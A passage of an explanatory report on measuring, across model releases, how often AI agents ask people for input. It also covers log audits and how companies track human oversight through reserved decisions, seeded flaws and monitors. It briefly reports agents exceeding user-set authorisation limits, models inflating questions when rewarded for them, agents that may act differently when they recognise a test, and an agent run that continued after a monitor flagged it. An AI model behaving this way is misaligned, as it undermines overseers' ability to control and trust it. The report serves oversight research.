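The question may itself lead the copy to notice a gap, so this measure will be somewhat too high. The testers should ask copies from the complete tasks the same question, to see how often an agent reports a gap that isn't there. An agent's written reasoning is also evidence, but developers of closed models often withhold it. Deng and colleagues needed this reasoning to measure how often models ignored a problem they had noticed, so their measurement covers only models whose reasoning was available.

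The model's settings also have to stay the same from one release to the next. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, ran successive GPT models on the same 110 programming tasks in one harness. GPT-5.4 took an average of 24.4 actions per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8. But changing GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from medium to extra high raised its average from 24.2 to 43.4, a larger difference than the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study didn't count questions, but a change of setting could easily hide a real change in how often a model asks for human input, or be mistaken for one.

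Even the rule about when an agent may ask questions can greatly affect its results. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Luna ask throughout the work instead of only before it started coding, the share of tasks it completed fell from 49% to 26%.

The simulated user is a weak point in many tests. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task. When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question, its success on complete action tasks fell from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user invented restrictions and the agent followed them. Stored answers avoid this problem. *SWE-Clar* has a second model check each reply before the agent sees it. That model sent replies to 561 of 4,418 questions back for revision, and 46% of those went from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong.

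Testers also need to be sure that the simulated user and the scoring model haven't changed between releases. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used GPT-4o as the evaluator in May 2026 and again in June, under the same dated model name. The effect averaged 1.18 in May and was zero in all eight June runs. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update. Testers can avoid this problem by using models whose weights they hold themselves. They can also rerun one such model as a reference agent with every new release. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed.

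Since the harness affects asking too, testers should run a second series in the product as its developer ships it.

### What repeated measurement looks like

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, shows that one person can run such a series cheaply. Parikh writes a set of prompts, freezes it, and sends it to every model on a panel. The scoring method depends on the behaviour. A program scores replies to yes-or-no prompts by matching the word. For open replies, several language models apply a list of codes written by a person, and a person who can't see the models' labels checks a sample. For coding agents, Parikh compares a record of the agent's actions with its claims. This last method suits a test of whether agents ask for input, because the harness can log every question and the finished files show what the agent assumed.

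One assay measures how models respond when a user invites agreement. Models answer yes or no to 20 choices between two reasonable options, asked once neutrally and once with "right?" at the end. Adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 percentage points in the oldest GPT model and lowered it by 28 in the newest. In Claude models, the effect went from +7 to −32 points. Two models released during the study followed the same trend, which is better evidence than a trend that fits only old data.

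The assay also shows how much results can depend on wording. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement rose above the neutral level in all 45 models. A test of whether models ask for input should include several wordings of each gap, or it may measure how models respond to a particular phrase.

A larger version of the study, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), warns against comparing only the oldest and newest models. In one series of Claude releases, the effect of "right?" was +7, −12, −19, −42, −32 and −39 points, so the size of the change depends heavily on which releases are compared. Newer models are also usually more capable, and the study can't separate the effect of being newer from the effect of being more capable.

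Parikh's simpler assays cost a median of three cents in computing per model, and the test of coding agents costs about two dollars per set-up. That test has only six scenarios with three runs each, far too few to detect a small change. An adequate test of whether agents ask for input would cost more. In *PersonaCUABench*, a run averaged between $0.26 and $3.26 at list prices, depending on the model. At those prices, running 300 tasks in three versions each would cost roughly $230 to $2,900 per release. Most companies that depend on agents could afford that, and the expense would be trivial for a developer.

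### How many blockers a comparison needs

A test has to be large enough to tell a real drop from luck. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from p₁ to p₂, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent blockers per release is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 60% to 50%, this formula gives 385 blockers, and a slightly more exact one gives about 390. For a fall from 60% to 58%, the first formula gives about 9,500, roughly 25 times as many, because the difference is a fifth as large.

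HiL-Bench has 1,131 blockers. If they were independent, it could detect a fall of about 6 points from 60%. But an agent that misunderstands a task may miss all of its blockers at once, so several blockers in one task provide less information than the same number in separate tasks. The effective number is

effective blockers = total blockers / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the average number of blockers per task and ρ is the correlation between blockers in the same task. HiL-Bench has 3.77 blockers per task. If ρ were 0.3, its 1,131 blockers would be worth about 620 independent ones, and the smallest fall it could reliably detect would be about 8 points.

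Repeating each task doesn't help much either. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times to test whether agents stay within the limits that users set. Three models overstepped in more than half of all runs. On tasks where they overstepped at least once, they did so in 83–86% of runs on average. If repeat runs of an asking task had a correlation of 0.7, four runs would give only as much information as 1.3 separate tasks, by the same formula. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore write more tasks rather than repeat existing ones.

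Giving both releases the same blockers helps, provided testers compare results blocker by blocker. Evidence of a change comes only from blockers that one release asked about and the other didn't. Suppose 15% of blockers prompt a question only from the old release, and 5% only from the new one. Recall has then fallen by 10 points, and a paired test needs about 155 independent blockers to detect the fall, compared with 390 for an unpaired test. If the releases still differed on 20% of blockers, detecting a 2-point fall would take about 3,900.

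Testers should check these calculations by comparing a release with itself. Badertdinov and Golubev split repeated runs by the same agent into two halves and compared them on six measures of how it worked. The halves appeared to differ on at least one measure in 31% of the splits, and on three or more in 0.8%. A team that tracks recall, precision, timing and several kinds of gap should also expect false alarms, so it should decide beforehand which measure counts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews five earlier studies of how models change and finds that none gives the smallest change it could have detected. Without that figure, a finding of "no change" may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

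### Detecting a slow decline

If recall falls by only 2 points with each release, comparing neighbouring releases will usually miss the decline. A trend line uses all the releases together. The table shows how many independent blockers per release would give an 80% chance of detecting this decline if recall starts at 60%.

| Releases in the trend | Recall at the last release | Blockers needed per release |
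|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 9,500 |
| 4 | 54% | 960 |
| 6 | 50% | 280 |
| 8 | 46% | 115 |
| 10 | 42% | 60 |

The requirement shrinks quickly as releases are added because they provide more data and extend the range over which the slope is measured. But the table assumes that, apart from sampling error, every release falls exactly on a straight line. If releases also vary by about 5 points for other reasons, such as a different mix of training data, adding blockers won't remove that variation. With six releases, the uncertainty in the slope (its standard error) can't fall below about 1.2 points per release, which is large compared with a true decline of 2 points per release. With ten releases, it can fall to about 0.55.

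The choice of models can also create or hide a trend. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asks models to name things such as a tree or a tool, and measures how unusual their answers are. It compared 58 models within six developers' families, because pooling developers could produce a false trend if the newest models came from developers whose models give conventional answers. Later releases gave more conventional answers, with a correlation of −0.27 that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. When small and large models were separated, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily explain. A test of whether agents seek human input should likewise compare each small model with the same developer's previous small model.

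Developers need a warning before ten releases have gone by, and a cumulative control chart is designed for this. After each release, the testers take the shortfall from the normal level of recall, subtract an allowance for ordinary variation, and add the result to a running total that can't go below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + normal recall − measured recall − allowance)

Suppose normal recall is 60% and the test has 600 effective blockers, which gives each measurement a standard error of 2 points. A common choice is to set the allowance at half a standard error (1 point) and raise the alarm when the total exceeds four standard errors (8 points).

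| Release | Measured recall | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 57% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 58% | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 56% | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 57% | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 55% | 4 | 12 |

The sixth release triggers the alarm. No two releases in the table differ by more than 4 points, which is less than the roughly 5.5 points this test requires for a significant difference between two releases. With these settings, a model family whose recall stayed at 60% would cause a false alarm about once in 340 releases. However, if recall dropped by 2 points and stayed there, the alarm would take about eight releases on average. The chart also needs a reliable figure for normal recall, which should come from several earlier releases, because any error in that figure is added to the total at every release.

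### What can spoil the comparison

**Leaked tasks.** A new release looks better than it is if its developer has trained on the test tasks. For this reason, Parikh recommends using fresh scenes alongside the frozen ones. Testers could replace a fifth of the tasks at each release and also run the previous model on the new ones, so that scores on the old and new sets can be compared. If the new model does much better than the previous one on the old tasks but no better on the new ones, it was probably trained on the old tasks or something close to them. Tasks given to a hosted model pass through the developer's servers, so testers need an agreement that the developer won't train on them.

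A test can also saturate. If every release asks about 95% of the blockers, recall still has plenty of room to fall, but the test no longer measures the subtle gaps where a decline might start. Testers should add harder blockers and report those results separately.

A tool called ask_human, or an instruction that mentions a helpful colleague, may signal to a model that information is missing from the task. A later release that had learned this cue could ask for input reliably in the test but seldom elsewhere. Testers can look for this by renaming the tool and removing the mention of a colleague while leaving the same information out, or by building tasks from real requests. They can also check the results against records of real use.

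If a developer trains a model on the measure by rewarding questions, the model will ask more of them. De Min and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, on two of their seven kinds of picture task, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a separate reward for a valid request for help. When a request earned 0.5 or 0.75, accuracy rose from 11% to 37–39%, with about one request per task. When a request earned 1, the model made 15 requests per task and rarely answered correctly. Testers could not detect this difference from recall alone, but they could by including tasks with no gap, where the overtrained model would keep asking. A model that has learned to ask only about the kinds of gap in the test is harder to detect, so testers should leave some kinds out of any published description.

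A newer model may be able to infer missing information that the previous release could get only by asking a person. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41% on the questions about what the client wanted when Li and colleagues gave it only the request and the files, with no client to question.

The runs in which the agent has nobody to ask measure this directly. Testers can also count the blockers that each release neither asks about nor gets right. Out of 100 blockers, an old release might ask about 60 and get 4 of the rest right, leaving 36 wrong. A new one might ask about 50 and get 20 of the rest right, leaving 30 wrong. Its recall has fallen by 10 points, but its work has improved, so its greater competence justifies the decline. If testers drop blockers that the new release can infer, they have to drop them for the old release too, or the two scores will cover different blockers.

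### Matching results to explanations

The table lists the most useful combinations of results, compared with the previous release. More than one can occur at once.

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Recall falls, but the agent is right more often with nobody to ask, and fewer blockers end up wrong | The agent works out facts that it used to ask for, so the decline is warranted |
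| Recall and noticing both fall, and the agent is right no more often with nobody to ask | The agent overlooks more gaps |
| Recall falls, noticing is steady, and needless questions on complete tasks also fall | The agent has become more reluctant to ask about anything |
| Recall falls, noticing is steady, and needless questions don't fall | The agent chooses worse questions |
| Recall rises, and needless questions rise with it | The agent asks more about everything, perhaps because training rewarded questions |
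| Recall is steady or rising on old tasks but falls on new tasks of the same difficulty | The old tasks have leaked, or the developer has trained on similar ones |
| Recall is steady in the standard harness but falls in the product | The product's instructions, tools or permissions have changed |
| The unchanged reference model's recall moves too | The simulated user, the scoring or the test harness has changed |
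| Recall is steady in every test, but questions become rarer in real use | Users' requests have fewer gaps, or the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Recall drifts down by less than the margin of error each time, and the control chart raises an alarm | A slow decline, which the other rows can help to explain |

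## What records of real use show

Tests with planted gaps show what an agent does when a researcher has removed a fact. A developer can learn how often agents ask questions in ordinary work by counting the questions in its own product's logs. Anthropic published such a count for Claude Code in February 2026, in a study that also measured how much autonomy users give it.

### Counting questions in sessions nobody reads

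The basic unit is the turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Suppose a manager requests a sales report and Claude asks whether she means fiscal quarters. Her answer starts a second turn, which she interrupts when she sees Claude open the wrong year's folder. Claude's ask rate is then 50% per turn but 100% per session. If a new release split the same work into more turns, the rate per turn would fall even if Claude asked just as many questions.

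Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, another study of Claude Code logs, defines a turn as the interactions between two human inputs. Under that definition, an unanswered question doesn't end a turn, so the two studies' rates per turn aren't comparable.

Software can time a turn, but someone has to read the session to judge how hard the task was or why Claude stopped. Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's researchers from reading users' sessions, so they have Claude do it. Claude gets a transcript and fixed instructions, for example to rate the complexity of the user's goal. It can answer that the transcript doesn't show this. To find out why turns ended, Claude analysed each pause and grouped similar reasons. The researchers then merged some groups and edited their names.

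Researchers can check Claude's labels against internal data and the software's automatic records. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later report on Claude Code, more than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. Automatic records can't similarly confirm that a question was needed.

### Questions and interruptions

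In 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted Claude more often on complex tasks, but their rate rose more slowly.

Anthropic also found that Claude paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. But only the comparison with simple tasks is evidence of whether Claude asks more when it has more reason to.

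Anthropic takes Claude's higher ask rate on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The higher rate is weak evidence, because complex tasks probably contain more gaps that only the user can fill. Suppose 10% of turns on simple tasks and 40% on complex ones contain such a gap, and Claude asks in 7% and 16% of turns. If every question concerns a gap, Claude has asked about 70% of the gaps on simple tasks and only 40% on complex ones, although its ask rate has more than doubled.

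The table gives the most common reasons for stopping, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it a technical detail it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic output | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
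| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The percentages for Claude's reasons for stopping add up to 92%, so they presumably leave out turns that ended because the work was done. Only 13% of the stops are plainly about an unclear request. A choice between approaches may also depend on what the user wants, or it may be a technical matter Claude could have settled itself.

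Changes outside the model could change the counts in several of these categories. If users gave Claude standing access to their accounts, requests for credentials would disappear and the number of stops would fall by about an eighth, with nothing lost. Anthropic notes that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it changes anything, may affect how often it asks. Anyone who tracks an ask rate from logs should therefore report each kind of stop separately.

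### Two readings of lighter supervision

Users with 750 sessions let Claude run without manual approval about twice as often as new users did. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from checking each action before it happens to letting Claude run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

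Records of how Anthropic's own staff used Claude fit this account. Between August and December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But these are interventions by people, so they don't show whether Claude asked for input less often. The success rate also relies on Claude's own judgment of which tasks succeeded.

The other reading is that agents get less human supervision on harder tasks. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to run their own agents, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, for example when a user's message was only material for the agent to moderate. When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly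 always right. So at least about 13% of calls on the simplest tasks and 33% on the most complex had no human involvement visible in the logs.

Anthropic offers two likely explanations. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who grant more independence. Both are plausible, but even if they are correct, the complex tasks are no better supervised.

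The rise in interruptions is also less reassuring than it looks, because only 32% of interruptions supplied context or corrections. If that share is the same for all users, such interruptions rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. Experienced users' turns may also contain more actions. In Anthropic's later report, a prompt led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but if experience lengthens turns in the same proportion, interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75.

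The curves may not show ordinary users changing their habits, either. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Anthropic has now made auto mode the default in terminal sessions, so a repeat of the study would partly measure the effect of the new default.

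Both readings can be true. A developer may catch most mistakes in code she can run and test, but few in a legal summary that takes as much expertise to check as to write. To see which reading fits better, researchers would need to know how many of an agent's serious mistakes people stop in time. A count of interruptions leaves out the mistakes nobody noticed.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Trends in logs can come from changes in who uses the product and what they use it for. The longest turns in Claude Code, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests they shortened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

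The same thing can happen to an ask rate. In this invented example, the agent asks more often on both kinds of task, but its overall rate falls.

| | Simple tasks: share of turns | Simple tasks: ask rate | Complex tasks: share of turns | Complex tasks: ask rate | Overall ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 6% | 50% | 16% | 11.0% |
| April | 80% | 7% | 20% | 18% | 9.2% |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Applying April's ask rates to January's mix of tasks corrects for it and gives 12.5%, a rise of 1.5 points. A changing mix can also hide a decline. If complex tasks had grown to 80% of turns while the ask rate fell to 14% on those tasks and 5% on other tasks, the overall rate would still have risen to 12.2%.

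Anthropic's later report, which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, shows a large change in the kinds of work people used it for. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Any trend in Claude Code's overall ask rate across those months would be hard to interpret without separate rates for each kind of work.

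The report counts decisions rather than questions. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to itself or to the user. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

Counting decisions can reveal choices that Claude makes without asking, which a count of questions would miss. If Claude silently chooses calendar quarters, no question appears in the log, but Claude has made a planning decision that would have been the manager's. A fall in users' share of planning decisions on the same kind of task would be a warning sign, though some users may simply want Claude to plan. The published shares are averages over the seven months, so they don't show whether users' share is falling.

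### Waiting for people

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce for the company's staff, and that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The study also found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

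Park (2026) gives the same 80% in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, and explains how the researchers counted agents' hours. They added up the time of agents working in parallel, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee.

The 80% presumably includes time when Claude has finished and the person hasn't sent the next instruction, as well as time when Claude is blocked by its own questions. If Claude works for 12 minutes and the user returns 48 minutes later, 80% of the hour counts as waiting even though Claude asked nothing.

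Even so, a company whose agents spend most of the day waiting has a motive to make them ask less, and its staff may welcome that. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an engineer from the study who compares agents to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. If every request seems equally urgent, people can't easily tell which ones deserve their attention.

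But catching an agent's guess may be harder than answering its question. Hochstein reports that a person in marketing and communications would need 12 hours to read a week's output from their agents, and a person in engineering and research would need 424 hours. An engineer who did nothing else in a 40-hour week would get through about 9% of it. So if an agent mentions a guess somewhere in its output, the engineer will probably never see it.

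Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In the ask-or-guess inequality, c should include the person's time and any harm from the delay. An idle agent does little harm in itself. For example, 48 minutes of waiting on Tuesday hardly matters if the sales report is due on Friday.

One way to reduce agents' questions is to write the answers down in advance, as Fortin (2026) recommends in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, a post on the blog of a company that sells software for managing agents' requests. At Anthropic, the number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. A rule that "quarter" always means fiscal quarter, for example, gives agents information they lacked, so the ask rate should fall.

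But written information goes out of date, and an agent that relies on it has no reason to ask. Agents kept sending one Anthropic employee requests for T-shirts and mugs because of a months-old document, long after the employee's responsibilities had changed. That mistake was easy to notice, but an outdated rule about who may see customers' data might not be.

Fortin also advises making questions quicker to answer by having the agent offer two or three options and recommend one. Fortin estimates that such a question takes ten seconds to answer, compared with ten minutes for one that sends the person looking through several tabs. This saves the person's attention without making the agent guess more. Suppose a wrong guess takes 100 minutes to fix and the person always knows the answer. A ten-minute question is then worth asking only when the agent is less than 90% sure. That threshold rises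 to 99.8% for a ten-second question, so a company that makes questions this quick should want its agents to ask more of them.

### What the logs leave out

The main gap in logs is that they don't show when an agent should have asked a question but didn't, so a session with no questions may include a wrong guess that the user never noticed.

Logs may also record an agent's message as a person's, so when one agent answers another's question, the answer may be counted as human input. Anthropic's employees use 22% of their interactive sessions to manage agents, up from 10%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and some have built agents that sort other agents' requests. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, warns that messages written by a model can look the same as messages typed by a person. A check of 100 messages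 from its most advanced user found no obvious errors, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

Anthropic's later report leaves out non-interactive agent use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. People may review this work afterwards in systems that the logs don't cover, so a developer needs other evidence of oversight, such as the company-level measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

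### Auditing silent sessions

A developer could estimate how many questions are missing by examining a random sample of silent sessions, those in which the agent asked nothing. For each important decision that the agent made alone, a reviewer would answer these questions:

1. Did the request, the files or a current standing instruction settle the matter, or could the agent have settled it by looking further?
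2. Would a different answer have changed the work?
3. Given how sure the agent could reasonably be, was the expected loss from a wrong choice greater than the cost of asking?
4. Had the user or the organisation reserved this decision for a person?

A session contains a missed question if the agent didn't ask about an unsettled decision that would have changed the work and was worth raising, or if it made a decision reserved for a person. The reviewer should consider only what the agent could have known before it acted. Otherwise, the reviewer may judge guesses by how they turned out. The reviewer should also mark close calls so that the developer can report the estimate with and without them.

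The reviewer will usually be a model, because sessions are private and numerous. The developer first has to find out how often that model is wrong. People can label sessions they are allowed to read, such as those of consenting users or the public collection SWE-chat, from which Anthropic drew examples for its report. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. To get around this, the developer could show users three of the agent's assumptions after a session and ask which were wrong and which they would have wanted the agent to ask about. Users' answers are especially useful because a reviewing model may miss the same gaps as the agent.

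The labelled sessions give two figures. Sensitivity is the share of sessions with a missed question that the reviewing model flags, and specificity is the share of sessions without one that it correctly leaves unflagged. The developer can then correct the model's count:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an agent asks something in 1,500 of 10,000 sessions, leaving 8,500 silent ones. The reviewing model examines 1,000 of those and flags 12%. If its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95%, the true share is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%, so about 790 silent sessions contain a missed question. Sampling error adds a margin of about 2.7 percentage points either way.

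The estimate depends heavily on specificity because most silent sessions contain no missed question, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. At 90% specificity, the same 12% would imply a true share of only 2.9%, and at 88% it would imply none. To measure a specificity of about 95% to within two percentage points, the developer needs about 460 labelled sessions without a missed question. An audit that skips this step could count hundreds of false alarms as missed questions.

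With a reliable estimate, the developer can interpret a falling ask rate. Suppose 900 of the 1,500 sessions with questions included a warranted one. The agent therefore asked a warranted question in 53% of the roughly 1,690 sessions that called for one. In the next quarter, it asks in 1,200 sessions out of 10,000, and 720 of those include a warranted question. If the audit now finds 400 silent sessions with a missed question, the share has risen to 64%, and the agent is asking less often mainly because fewer sessions call for a question. If the audit finds 1,000, the share has fallen to 42%, and the agent is guessing more often. The developer should also audit some of the sessions with questions, since an agent that asks about the layout may still guess who is allowed to see the report.

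## Measuring human involvement in an organisation's decisions

An agent may ask people only about small matters. The sales manager could answer ten questions a day about charts, then approve the agent's proposal to send the figures to the board without having read the proposal. Her organisation therefore also needs to know whether people still make the most consequential decisions. Most work on measuring this is about companies that use AI agents to develop AI, but the methods would suit other organisations too.

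### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight as understanding a process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking agents' output for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is how much the organisation could provide, given its staff's expertise and time and the tools they have. The oversight gap compares demand with what people do in practice:

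oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula leaves out capacity because a company can have good reviewers and not use them. Suppose agents propose 400 changes a week that need careful review. Reviewers have time for 250 but carefully check only 150, which leaves a gap of 250. Using their full capacity would reduce the gap to 150, and closing the rest would take more reviewers, better tools or fewer changes that need review.

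Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Faster agents produce more work to check, and the stakes of each decision may rise. But agents that make fewer mistakes need less oversight, and agents that take over routine work free people to review. As with questions, a fall in human involvement does no harm if the need for it has fallen as much. Demand for oversight is hard to measure, partly because people disagree about how much speed to give up for safety, so Chan and colleagues track changes in demand rather than its absolute level.

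### Four records a company could keep

Of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, these four bear most directly on whether people still oversee important decisions.

| Metric | What the company records | Where the data come from | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI supplied options, analysis or a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and what oversight they exercised | A survey of researchers, ideally at each major sign-off | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations |
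| Researchers' time | The share of time spent on activities such as writing code, directing agents and reviewing their output | Software that classifies what is on researchers' screens | An hour of review may be careful or careless |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in samples of AI-generated work, their severity, when someone found them and what review the work received | The company's own reviews, tests and incident records | Defects that nobody finds don't appear |
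| Permission lists | Which actions agents may take and what human approval each one needs | The teams that set the permissions | Practice may differ from policy |

Retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap, but early results can mislead. Suppose one team carefully reviews 500 AI-written changes and finds 30 defects, while another skims 500 similar changes and finds five. The second team's code looks six times better until its defects cause failures. Chan and colleagues would therefore also record whether someone found each defect during review, before release or after release. The comparison is still unfair if riskier changes get closer review. A company could avoid this by assigning the level of review at random, at least for changes that are easy to undo.

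A permission list may require human approval for every change to live software while managers routinely grant exceptions, so the company has to check the list against logs of individual sessions. The list also doesn't show how reliable the agents are. If they have become much more reliable, letting them do more alone won't necessarily widen the gap.

The four records are more informative together. If the survey shows AI playing a larger part in major decisions and retrospectives turn up more defects, the gap is probably growing. But most of these measures reveal a change only after it has happened.

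### Reserved decisions and seeded flaws

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a more direct test of who decides. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use "handoff" for the gradual delegation of AI development to agents until no person is involved. They want companies to disclose three things about major decisions:

- A list of the decisions that only people may authorise, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model inside the company or shutting down agents.
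- The share of deliberately flawed proposals for these decisions that human reviewers reject.
- Every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

Some benchmarks test whether a model leaves important decisions to its user, but a list like this also commits the organisation. Companies have made few such commitments. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents do more of its research, but has not said which ones.

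Flawed proposals are necessary because an approval rate reveals little about the reviewers. Suppose reviewers approve 980 of the 1,000 proposals that agents submit. The table shows three situations that would produce this 98% approval rate, and what would happen in each if the company secretly added 50 flawed proposals.

| Reviewers | Real proposals with flaws | Flawed ones approved | Approval rate | Seeded flaws rejected, out of 50 |
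|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every flaw | 20 | 0 | 98% | 50 |
| Catch one flaw in five | 100 | 80 | 98% | 10 |
| Reject 2% at random without reading | 100 | 98 | 98% | 1 |

One seeded proposal might be a board report headed "fiscal third quarter" whose figures cover the calendar quarter. If reviewers reject 10 of the 50 seeded proposals, they probably catch about 20% of real flaws. If they also reject 20 real proposals, about 100 were probably flawed, and about 80 of those got through. This estimate is rough because there are only 50 seeded proposals, and the number that got through could be from about 40 to 160.

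This calculation assumes that the seeded flaws are as hard to spot as real ones and that the 20 real rejections were justified. The company should check both assumptions. It also needs to measure how often reviewers reject sound proposals, because reviewers who rejected everything would catch every seeded flaw. If reviewers approve a seeded proposal, the company must withdraw it before anyone acts on it.

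Other industries already use such tests. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose contents only the tester knows. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the results probably overstate real performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

The most consequential decisions are the hardest to test this way because they are rare. If executives reject all five flawed deployment proposals in a year, their true rejection rate could still be as low as 55%. A company could supplement those few cases with exercises based on past decisions, though executives would know that their answers wouldn't affect a real decision.

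Rejecting a bad proposal helps only if it happens in time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automatic monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the fix.

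### What companies report

AI companies already publish some figures on human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In mid-August, the company's researchers used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues report that this had risen to 5.7 by November, so each human workday had to cover 84% more agent work.

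The intervention figure is ambiguous in the same way as an ask rate. If it fell to 30%, agents might need less help, or people might have stopped looking closely. Either could also explain the fall in interventions by Anthropic's own staff during 2025. The figure also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well include many that nobody checked.

Anthropic states in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on measuring the pace of AI development, which states that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. They present this as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions. But "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves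 the result. The figure shows that people do less of the work, but it doesn't measure how carefully they approve it.

Pistillo and colleagues also calculate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. These figures count dedicated safety reviews but not the checks that engineers make on their own agents' work, so people may look at more than 0.01% of the activity.

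OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. This describes current practice, and a list of decisions reserved for people would turn it into a commitment that outsiders could check.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that companies publish such metrics, including interventions by task length, without saying what value would make them act. A reader of OpenAI's report can't tell whether an intervention rate of 30% would be a success or a reason to slow down. Test results for the models themselves can have clearer consequences. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI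 model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief said had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests.

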